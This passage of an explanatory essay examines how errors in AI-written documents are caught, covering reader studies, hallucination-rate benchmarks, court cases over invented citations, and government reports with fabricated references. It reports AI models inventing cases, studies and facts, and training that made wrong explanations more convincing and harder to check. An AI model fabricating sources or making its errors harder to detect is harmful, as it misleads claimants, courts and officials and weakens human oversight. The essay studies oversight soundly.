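| A missing step or fact | 39.4% | 2.5 times as many |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 4.5 times as many |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 4.3 times as many |

Readers therefore missed about three omissions in five. They were much better at spotting invented details, but those were easy to check because the picture and the description were both on the screen. Ana has nothing similar to check an invented paragraph of guidance against. The researchers also asked readers directly about errors, so the figures probably overstate what people notice in a letter unprompted.

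In other respects Ana may do better than these readers, who had nothing at stake and were judging other people's behavior. Readers who agreed with the model's verdict were somewhat less likely to report an error (a correlation of −0.29), and a refused applicant rarely agrees with the verdict. But readers may have disagreed because they had spotted an error, rather than the other way around.

A confident tone also reduced the odds that a reader would report an error, by about 39% compared with a neutral tone. If half of the readers would have reported an error in a neutral explanation, about 38% would do so in a confident one. The estimate covers both intact and faulty explanations, so some of the missing reports may have been false alarms. Readers' trust in the model hardly changed with the tone, which suggests that they did not realize the tone was affecting them.

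Readers who miss an error may not feel even a vague doubt that could prompt them to check. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the electrical brain activity of 27 people as they read AI-written text. Their responses to hallucinated words differed from those to other words only when they recognized the hallucination. The sample is small, and electrical recordings can miss some kinds of response.

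People also cannot rely on style to know when to be suspicious. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants rated how likely it was that a machine had written each news text, and their average ratings for human and AI texts were almost identical. This held for all six language models tested, including small ones that anyone can download. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study with a small group of specialists at one institution, found that fluent language and the way a text handles citations can mask factual errors. An invented source can therefore do harm beyond the claim it supports, because a citation makes the surrounding text look checked.

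### Whether explanations help people contest a decision

Agencies often respond to worries about AI by promising an explanation. An explanation helps the reader find an error only if it contains information the reader lacks.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested this with 19 undergraduates, who judged whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation. With 152 judgments in each condition, the difference is about four judgments, which is too small to show that explanations made the students worse, but there was no sign of a benefit. The students could work out much of the mathematics themselves, whereas weaker AI raters, which could not do so without extra reasoning time, improved a great deal when they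 saw the explanation.

The researchers then used AI raters to test ways of making errors easier to spot. It helped to add information from outside the original explanation, which was an external fact-check for factual questions and a comparison with other attempts at the same problem for mathematics. Rewriting the explanation in a different style did not help, nor did adding words that expressed the model's confidence more accurately.

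This suggests that a refusal letter would be more useful with a list of the payslips the model added up than with another paragraph about fairness. Ana could see from the list that the model had counted the $740 payslip twice. A list of every document in her file would also show her that the caseworker's note exists. Neither list would reveal the fraud score unless the agency chose to include it.

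A common way to explain a decision is to describe the smallest change that would have reversed it, such as "you would have qualified if you had earned $880 less." Ana can learn from this how to qualify next time, but the explanation depends on the assumption that the agency was right to count her earnings at $1,980. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that such explanations, along with other standard methods, are therefore of limited use to someone who thinks the decision is wrong.

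A decision is harder to explain when a person is involved. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes that when a person makes the final decision on a model's advice, the claimant also needs to understand how that person used the advice. In Ana's case, even a perfect account of the model's reasoning would still leave out the official's decision, which the official made before the model wrote anything.

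*Beyond Explanation* (2026) sets out five types of barrier to challenging an algorithmic decision: not knowing the reason, lacking access to evidence, having no body that will hear the challenge, unclear standards and the lack of an effective remedy. An explanation addresses only the first. These three papers offer mainly conceptual arguments, so they identify what an explanation leaves out but don't measure how many more people would win their challenges if they had it.

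### Whether better models solve the problem

One objection is that models are improving quickly, so their errors will soon be too rare to matter. This objection has considerable force when applied to total errors. In November 2025, the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones on a demanding test of factual recall, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, and on the current version the best model's correct answers exceed its wrong ones by 54 percentage points.

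The same test measures how often a model guesses when it does not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* takes all the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share to which it gave a wrong answer, as opposed to a partial answer or none. The firm calls this the hallucination rate. In autumn 2026 it differed enormously between leading models:

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
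|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

The OpenAI figures for GPT-6.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the other four from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

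A rate of 59% is calculated only over the questions the model did not get right, so it does not mean that 59% of the model's statements are false. The test also measures recall, while a drafting tool can be given the regulations and the claimant's file. The rate matters most when the file is incomplete. If Ana had forgotten to send one of her payslips, a model that guesses would fill in a plausible number instead of leaving the figure blank so that the official could ask her for it.

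A model that answers more questions correctly can also give more wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%. But Gemini gave a wrong answer to 11% of the questions it didn't get right, or nearly 5% of all questions, while Argon did so for 4% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 2% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. An agency choosing a drafting model from these three by correct answers alone would therefore pick the one that gives wrong answers most often.

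Better models may also change which errors remain. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five sets of questions and found that the most accurate models tended to be among those whose answers were hardest to judge from the explanation. The models differed mostly in how hard their wrong answers were to judge. The researchers also tested two small models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, at successive stages of training. On school arithmetic, AI raters that read Tulu's explanations caught 72% of the wrong answers they had missed when shown only the answer. After the developers trained Tulu to produce responses that people prefer, the figure fell to 60%. The researchers suggest that this training made wrong explanations more fluent, which removed cues that would have revealed the errors.

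*Variation in Verification* (2025) points to a similar mechanism. It paired 15 models that solved problems with 15 that checked the solutions. Solutions from stronger solving models less often contained surface errors, such as self-contradictions, which checkers reject most easily.

Readers find omissions hard to notice, and a new release does not necessarily make them rarer. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most frequent error in the explanations of six models they examined. More recently, GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's overall index but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software code, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. This is one test of one model, in a different field from benefits, but it shows that a model can improve in general while omitting more.

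Suppose an older model makes 100 errors in 1,000 letters, 60 that claimants can see and 40 that they cannot. If a newer model makes 90% fewer visible errors and 50% fewer hidden ones, 6 visible and 20 hidden errors remain. Claimants are clearly better off because both kinds of error fall, by 74% in total, but the hidden share rises from 40% to 77%. If complaints fall in proportion to visible errors, they drop by 90%, and an agency that judged the new model by its complaints would overestimate the improvement.

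Official letters may or may not be changing in this way. The experiments used mathematics, general knowledge and moral judgments, mostly with AI raters instead of people and with models that have since been surpassed. The evidence makes it plausible that a growing share of errors is hidden, but it gives no reason to expect more errors in total. To measure that share directly, an agency would have to compare letters from successive models with the complete case files and sort the errors by who could have found them.

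Claimants can use better models too. Ana could photograph the letter and ask a model to check it against the published regulations. It would have a good chance of finding the missing childcare deduction and the nonexistent paragraph, which until now required a lawyer. It would be better to use a different model from the agency's. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested six models on questions about medical images, found that a model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even when the researchers hid where the answer came from. Models that Park and colleagues tested detected omissions far less reliably than contradictions and inventions. A photograph of one letter also doesn't contain the caseworker's note, the fraud score or the pattern across thousands of applicants, so no model can find them there.

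## How are invented citations in court documents caught?

Fire-alarm oversight should work better in court than almost anywhere else. The opposing side has a motive to find errors, legal databases usually show whether a cited case exists, and the judge can punish the offender directly. If outsiders still miss many false citations in court, they will probably miss more of the errors in documents that have fewer readers and can't be checked against a similar database.

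The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a federal court in New York. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When Avianca's lawyers and the judge challenged the citations, the passenger's lawyers defended them and filed what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000, as Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings. He also made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Castel's main complaint was that they had lied when the citations were challenged instead of correcting the brief.

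### How opponents find false citations

Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, describes how a careful opposing lawyer checks citations. The lawyer looks up each one in Westlaw or Lexis, the commercial legal databases, and tries the court's own docket if nothing appears. This takes moments, but if the case exists, the lawyer then has to read it to see whether the quoted words are there and whether the decision supports the point.

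A lawyer who finds a false citation can warn the other side or go straight to the court. In April 2026 the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner warned Sullivan & Cromwell, its opponent in a New York bankruptcy case, about errors in an emergency motion. Sullivan & Cromwell reviewed its work and admitted in a letter to the court that its lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policies. The letter listed errors in the motion and in other past submissions, which nobody seems to have reported before the warning prompted the firm's review.

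A private warning did not work in *Flycatcher v. Affable*, another New York case. Lawyers for Top Experience, one of the defendants, sent Affable's lawyer a detailed list of false citations in a motion and asked him to correct it. He did nothing, so they wrote to the court. He then filed more AI-generated material, and at a hearing he gave answers that the judge mostly did not believe. In February 2026 the court entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost because of its lawyer's conduct, without a ruling on the merits. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* appears to cover the same case. In October the judge ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use, noting that the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

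These awards matter because checking an opponent's citations costs a client money. Barago's other examples suggest that courts grant them to lawyers who report invented citations but not to those who join in later.

| Case | Who first reported the false citations | What the opposing side received |
|---|---|---|
| *Williams v. Honl*, Oregon, 2026 | The opposing side | Just over $8,000 |
| *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners*, Arizona, 2026 | The opposing side | Fees for finding the citations and asking for sanctions |
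| *Support Community v. MPH International*, California, 2025 | The opposing side | Fees for part of its work on the errors |
| *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, New York, 2026 | Two of the defendants | Nothing for a third defendant, whose own reply had not mentioned the errors |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, California, 2025 | The court | Nothing |

In *Noland*, the offending lawyer paid $10,000 to the court. The opposing lawyers had also asked for fees, according to LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), but they seem to have learned of the fabrications only when the court asked the offending lawyer to explain them.

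A fee award is still uncertain. The lawyer has to check the citations before knowing whether any are false, and can recover the money only from someone who has it. People who represent themselves often don't have it, so lawyers have little financial reason to check their filings, even if those filings are more likely to contain false citations.

### When the judge has to look

Opposing lawyers sometimes miss false citations. In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided in March 2026, a federal appeals court found nonexistent cases and an imaginary quotation in a brief and remarked that the other side's failure to notice also "gives us pause". In November, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware fined two attorneys after the court itself discovered AI-invented authorities in a brief from the year before. The judge found that a third attorney, the local counsel, had also broken the rules of professional conduct,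 but did not fine him. The local counsel had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

*Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, is more troubling because the lawyers on both sides cited invented cases. One out-of-state lawyer had drafted with generative AI and the other had used an AI research tool. Neither verified the results, and the local lawyers had not reviewed the filings, according to Vaquill's *AI hallucination sanctions tracker*. The court found the false citations when it reviewed the papers. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court* reports that in June 2026 the court removed all four lawyers and told the clients to find new ones. It also fined the two out-of-state lawyers and barred them from the district for two years.

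An adversarial system depends on each side reading the other's work closely. A lawyer who lets a model write the reply may never open the cases the other side cited. If that habit spreads, lawyers will miss more of their opponents' false citations because they don't check the cases, which is also why they file false citations themselves.

Checking citations can take a judge a long time. In a letter in *An v. Archblock*, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) checked the citations in a self-represented party's motion one by one. One quotation was not in the cited case, so the judge searched for it and could not find it in any case, "in Delaware or elsewhere". The *Noland* court complained that it had spent excessive time tracking down invented authorities in an otherwise straightforward appeal.

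A clerk who looks up every citation before a hearing is doing police-patrol oversight. Judges seem reluctant to rely on patrols alone. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the court asked all parties to flag citation errors because the risk that such errors would "persist undetected" was otherwise too great.

### Checking by software

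Software could make both kinds of oversight take less work. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well AI agents find false citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI-written text was unlikely, and inserted errors into half of them. They added 300 AI-written statements of what a case had decided, most of them wrong. The agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

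GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its warnings were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding tool, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of its warnings were correct. Newer models have replaced both. Errors are rarer in ordinary briefs than in this test, so a larger share of a similar checker's warnings would be false.

Most of the models caught more than 80% of nonexistent cases and of citations that paired one case's name with another's reference. None could reliably detect wrong page numbers, partly because page numbers for many cases appear only in the paid databases. GPT-5 did best, catching 53% of these errors.

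Gaps in the free databases also cause false accusations. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not match. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5, the stronger model, often looked elsewhere before deciding. A litigant who relies on a weak checker could therefore accuse an honest opponent of inventing a case. The problem is smaller in Canada because the free public database CanLII covers almost every judgment since 2001. One Canadian tribunal said that checking a case took only "a simple search on CanLII."

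The agents also found more than ten citation mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. The lawyers' proofreading had missed these mistakes, so the result is encouraging for courts that might want to screen every filing. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free checking tools from the Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener. These tools would be most useful to people who cannot pay for Westlaw.

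### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on hallucinations in court. It grew from 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) to 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). About two thirds of the cases come from the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

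Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. He makes some exceptions, at his discretion, for rulings in which someone alleged AI use and the court did not confirm it. Each entry gives the court, the date, the type of party, the AI tool if known, the kind of hallucination and the penalty.

There is no field for who found the error, although some case descriptions mention it. Thomson Reuters searched Westlaw for roughly a month in the summer of 2025 and found 22 US cases in which courts or opposing parties had discovered nonexistent citations, but the total doesn't separate the two. To learn how much courts depend on opposing parties to catch these citations, someone would have to read the rulings and sort them by who found the error.

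The database also cannot be used to calculate a detection rate, because it contains only what somebody caught and a court then wrote about. If it lists one filing per case, the same list could result from courts and opponents catching 90% of about 2,600 filings with hallucinated material, or 5% of nearly 47,000. It also omits false citations that a lawyer withdrew after a phone call or that a judge ignored without comment.

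Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compared about 955 US entries with roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, which gives one documented case in about 41,000. Clio acknowledges that the true number is almost certainly higher. The comparison is also too broad, since many of those 40 million cases probably never produced a brief that could have contained false law.

A more useful comparison would be with AI-drafted filings that cite cases, but nobody knows how many there are. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California. But one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

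Charlotin has said he suspected "many, many, many more" cases than he had listed, but more recently he said there are not that many overall. Both could be true, since courts handle so many filings that even a large number of missed errors would be a small share. To settle the question, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of briefs and count how many of the false ones anyone had reported.

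### What slips through

False descriptions of real cases are harder to catch than invented cases. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Sterne Kessler's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings and Orders* describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiff cited two cases that did not exist, ten that did not contain the words quoted from them and twelve that did not support the point they were cited for. A search for the case names would have exposed only the two that did not exist.

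A quick and accurate alarm may not remove a false description. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the plaintiffs filed a brief on January 22, 2026. The defendants reported invented quotations and legal propositions in it on January 27, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day. Brinsa compares the two versions in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* and finds that the corrected one dropped the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate accounts of the cases. The defendants had to complain again. The court eventually ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500, though his clients won the dispute.

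When a motion is unopposed, there is no opposing lawyer, the main person who would raise the alarm. If a lender sues over a debt and the borrower never responds, a false citation in the lender's brief will come to light only if the judge or a clerk checks it, and a judge with hundreds of uncontested cases has little reason to start with the citations. Errors that nobody catches would also be missing from Charlotin's list.

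Most of the cases in the database involve people without lawyers, according to Hicks. Liu and colleagues note that these people often do not know that AI can invent cases and have no access to the commercial databases. They are also bad at raising the alarm when a lawyer on the other side files something false. A tenant facing a landlord's lawyer is much less likely to look up the lawyer's citations than the lawyer is to look up the tenant's. The database may therefore exaggerate the share of false citations that come from people without lawyers, because trained opponents read their filings.

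### False citations in judges' own orders

An invented case does more harm in a judge's order than in a brief, because it may already have helped to decide the dispute. In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, the trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted, which is common practice in busy courts. The judge did not notice that the order cited cases that did not exist. The wife pointed this out on appeal, and the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order in June 2025, but this correction depended on her being able to appeal. The trial judge's order appears to be the first known ruling in which a judge sided with a party that seemingly relied on AI-invented cases, according to *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*.

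Two federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025. Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. About three weeks later, a defense lawyer wrote to him about false quotations and misstated case outcomes in the opinion, and Neals withdrew it the next day. Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public education. The state's lawyers questioned errors in the order within days, and he replaced it.

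Neither judge said publicly at the time that AI was involved. The public learned this in October, when Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, published their replies to his questions. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT, and one of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. The lawyers who raised the alarms could prove that the orders were wrong, but Grassley's inquiry was needed to establish the cause.

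The losing side noticed the errors in all three cases. But a lawyer may hesitate to accuse a judge who will decide the rest of the case.

The judges responded by adding checks before publication. Neals adopted a written AI policy for his chambers. Wingate began requiring a second law clerk to review every draft and attach printed copies of the cases it cites. In interim guidance issued on July 31, 2025, the federal courts' administrative office had told judges and staff to verify AI output and left detailed policies to individual courts. California now requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinations, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). None of these measures involves an outside inspector who samples finished rulings, so the losing party remains the main check on them.

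### Have sanctions reduced the flow?

The number of cases in Charlotin's database fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert also gives 117 for the fourth quarter, but that figure covers less than eight weeks. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

The fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin keeps adding older rulings to his database. It listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. If second-quarter rulings were spread evenly, the November figures imply that it now contains about 1,630 from the period up to that date, so roughly 175 were missing in May. The third-quarter total may still rise as he adds more. Rulings also lag behind filings, so a drop in rulings this autumn partly reflects what people filed months ago. For example, the Delaware magistrate judge's decision in November concerned a brief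 from 2025.

Liu and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion in June 2026. They asked eight generations of ChatGPT to write legal documents and found that the share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.2% with a version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. But the newest model they tested dates from late 2025, and their count of false filings stops before the recent decline, so Charlotin's explanation may well hold for the models people use now.

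Sanctions are harder to credit. Courts have punished lawyers for invented citations since *Mata* in 2023, yet the number of cases kept climbing for more than two years. Penalties in the first quarter of 2026 came to $145,000, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave*. That averages about $310 for each of the 462 cases in Charlotin's list for that quarter, although the two sources may not cover exactly the same cases. Lawyers probably care more about the embarrassment and the risk to their careers than about the fine. Someone who goes to court once without a lawyer may never have heard of the sanctions.

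Courts also tend to go easier on those who confess. In August 2026, Choe-Groves (2026), sitting in the Delaware federal court, declined to sanction a lawyer for filing AI-drafted errors because he understood how serious they were, but warned that further mistakes might lead to sanctions. The lawyers in *Mata* and *Flycatcher* made their position much worse by giving false explanations. Leniency toward those who confess encourages people to correct a filing once someone complains, which makes fire-alarm oversight more effective. It also weakens the incentive to check before filing, since a lawyer who expects to be forgiven after a prompt apology can wait to see whether anybody notices the errors.

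Charlotin's data would allow a rough test of deterrence, because each entry records the date and whether the party had a lawyer. Sanctions should deter lawyers more, since lawyers read about them and can lose their licenses. If cases involving lawyers fell much faster than cases involving people without lawyers, that would be some evidence for deterrence, though lawyers may also have switched to better research tools. Even commercial legal research systems that look up real sources hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries in an evaluation cited in *Commit or Abstain?*.

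Several states are tightening the duty to verify citations. Florida has changed its court rules so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. California's bar has proposed a similar duty for lawyers, and Texas has proposed one for anyone who signs a filing. A clerk can quickly check that a case exists, but checking that a filing describes it accurately takes much longer. If models stop inventing cases but continue to misdescribe real ones, sanctions could therefore fall faster than the number of misleading briefs.

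## Who finds errors in reports and memos?

Reports and memos influence decisions, but no opposing lawyer checks them, and outsiders usually have no formal right to contest them. Their errors are discovered only if somebody takes an interest. Three documents from 2025 show who tends to do so.

### The Make America Healthy Again report

On May 22, 2025, the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, led by the US Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. A week later, the nonprofit news outlet NOTUS reported that seven of the sources cited in the report did not seem to exist. According to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*, reporters had spent five days going through all 522 citations.

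*The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* describes how NOTUS reporters checked the report's citations. They looked for each study in the journal issue where it had supposedly appeared. They searched Google for one exact title and found only the MAHA report. They also wrote to the researchers named as authors. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, replied that she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety listed under her name.

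Writing to researchers also exposed errors that a title search would have missed. The commission cited a real review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but one of the review's statisticians told NOTUS that the review did not cover psychotherapy. Another researcher said her study, which the commission cited in a passage on children's sleep, was about college students.

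Keyes could have recognized the false citation immediately, but she had no particular reason to read the commission's footnotes and was surprised to hear of it. The people best able to recognize an invented study may never open the document that cites it, so journalists have to bring it to their attention.

The administration removed the seven references and said the substance of the report was unchanged. KFF Health News' *MAHA Report Review Finds Erroneous, Made Up References; AI Use Suspected* noted that the White House called the errors "formatting issues" and did not confirm that anyone had used AI. The invented studies look very much like hallucinations, but the reporters could prove only that the studies were missing and could not show how they got into the report.

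### Deloitte's welfare report

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He immediately suspected that AI had invented the book, because he had never heard of it and its title was outside her field (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). He told journalists, and the *Australian Financial Review* broke the story in late August.

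Deloitte eventually deleted a dozen references to two works that Crawford never wrote, two references to a nonexistent report by a Swedish professor, and a quotation from two nonexistent paragraphs of a Federal Court judgment (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*).

After a journalist asked about the report, a deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations forwarded the enquiry to Deloitte and asked for an answer by the end of the day, according to an email the department released. The department's own review of the final report seems to have been rushed. Under a timetable proposed in emails from July 1, it would send its comments by the end of the next day. Staff may have read earlier drafts, but that is very little time to check the references in a report of this length.

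The corrected version went online on October 3, just before a long weekend. In it, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a system the department licensed and hosted. Deloitte said the model had helped with "traceability and documentation gaps", but did not explicitly say that the model had invented the references. A source told Tadros and Karp that the firm's internal review had blamed human error and reached no conclusion about AI. Checking the report also led Deloitte to correct citations in a companion document, its *Statement of Assurance* (2025).

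Deloitte (2025) accepted in a letter of apology that it had not followed appropriate review processes. It repaid A$97,587, about 22% of the contract. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) reports that officials disclosed the sum when Greens senator Barbara Pocock questioned them at a Senate hearing. The Finance Department admitted at the same hearing that it had learned of the errors from the media. Politicians found out what the government had done about the errors after others had found them.

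Deloitte and the department maintained that the recommendations still stood. Rudge answered that nobody could trust the recommendations, because AI had done the core analysis. Outsiders can't easily settle this disagreement. Anyone can check whether a book exists, but checking an analysis of a computer system requires the system's code and the department's files.

### The police report on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans

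On October 16, 2025, a safety advisory group convened by Birmingham City Council decided that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend a match at Aston Villa on November 6. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing, and they delivered a report for a meeting on October 24. The report described a 2023 match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United that never took place. The police also exaggerated what Maccabi fans had done during the disorder around a 2024 match against Ajax in Amsterdam.

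Somebody leaked the report to the press. On November 23 the *Sunday Times* published an article in which the Dutch police disputed parts of the report. For example, the report linked more than 200 of the fans to the Israeli military, but a spokesman for the Amsterdam police said his force would never have had such intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post.

On December 1, John Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told members of Parliament that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos on the date in question. He was unusually well equipped to check the report. He chairs a supporters' group at Leeds United and had visited Amsterdam to find out what had happened there, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025).

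The source of the fictitious match took longer to establish. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee in December that it came from "social media scraping", and in January that it came from a Google search. Both times he denied that the force had used AI. On January 12 he wrote to correct himself, saying that the match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that he had not intentionally misled the committee, because others in the force knew about the use of Copilot but had not told him.

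The invented match attracted the most attention, but it first appeared after the ban. Other AI errors came earlier. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that Copilot had also produced some of the key claims about Amsterdam. It found false AI-derived information in a letter that a police commander sent on October 10, six days before the decision, in reply to the group's chair, who had asked for a clearer rationale.

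It is uncertain how much those claims influenced the ban. The police did not repeat them in their briefing on October 16, and they had real intelligence that the match was high-risk. But Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, told the Home Secretary in a letter, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation.

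Several people could have objected sooner. The advisory group accepted the police account although official Dutch reports were available. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, told the committee he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, but in the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted that intelligence.

| | MAHA report | Deloitte report | Police report |
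|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the press reported errors | 7 days | Less than a month | 30 days |
| Who found them | Reporters, with help from the researchers cited | A legal academic | Reporters with a leaked copy and the Dutch police, then a government adviser |
| Time from the first press report to an official admission of AI use | No admission found | About 6 weeks | 50 days |
| What followed | Removal of seven references | Corrections, an apology and a partial refund | An inspection, a parliamentary inquiry and a misconduct investigation |

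The alarm over the police report came too late to change the decision. The *Sunday Times* article appeared 17 days after Aston Villa had played the match without away fans. In August 2026, the police watchdog, IOPC (2026), said it was investigating Guildford, who had by then left the force, and four others. One is a staff member who allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

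Luck also played a part in these discoveries. Rudge worked at the same university as the supposed author, and Mann knew football. A false reference to an obscure foreign report might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Lawyers who read the draft first

An institution can also employ people to find errors before anyone relies on a text. In the US House of Representatives, the Office of the Legislative Counsel turns members' ideas into legal language and reviews drafts written by others. This resembles a police patrol because the office does not wait for a complaint, but its lawyers work on whatever members bring them instead of choosing a sample. The office requested $18.4 million for fiscal year 2026 (Burke 2025, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*).

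In August 2026, Owen Dahlkamp reported for Politico that congressional staff and outside groups were sending the office error-ridden bills written with Claude and ChatGPT. He had interviewed eight current and former officials who work or have worked with the office. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarizes what they described:

- A draft may confuse a tax credit with a deduction, an exclusion or a grant.
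- It may define "state" as the 50 states, which can shut Washington, DC, and tribal nations out of a federal program.
- It may refer to the wrong section of existing law.

Outsiders would have trouble catching such mistakes in time. A tribal government might discover the faulty definition only after the bill had become law and an agency had rejected its application. The office also handles many texts that the public never sees. In the 2023–2024 Congress, the office prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times the 10,564 that members introduced.

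One person who has advised the office said its lawyers now spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would need to write them from scratch. The office's own figures are weaker evidence of a surge in requests. In the first 13 months of the current Congress, it received 23,239 requests, up 5.7% from 21,979 in the same period of the previous one. The 72% rise that Politico cited covers only the first 60 days of each Congress. After those 60 days, the office received 17,616 requests, about 6% fewer than in the same part of the previous Congress.

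If AI is straining the office, it is probably because each request takes longer. For example, if a third of requests came with AI-written text and took 50% longer than the rest, the workload would rise by about 17% with no increase in the number of requests. Warren Burke, who heads the office, told Congress in March 2026 that he was "bracing for AI to expand our workload". He added that text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to review, whether a person or a computer wrote it.

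If the staff doesn't grow, extra work means that members wait longer or lawyers read each draft less closely. The office has hired many more attorneys, but their average experience has fallen by 22% since the 2019–2020 Congress, and 58% have served less than ten years. Experience helps a lawyer notice when a plausible definition leaves somebody out.

None of this shows how many AI errors the office misses. According to The Next Web, Politico reported that no bill put to a vote had turned out to be entirely AI-written. That could mean the lawyers are doing their job, or that staff do not admit to using AI, which one staffer described as taboo. In one known case, from June 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna drew criticism for an amendment summary written with Claude, though she said AI had not written the amendment itself.

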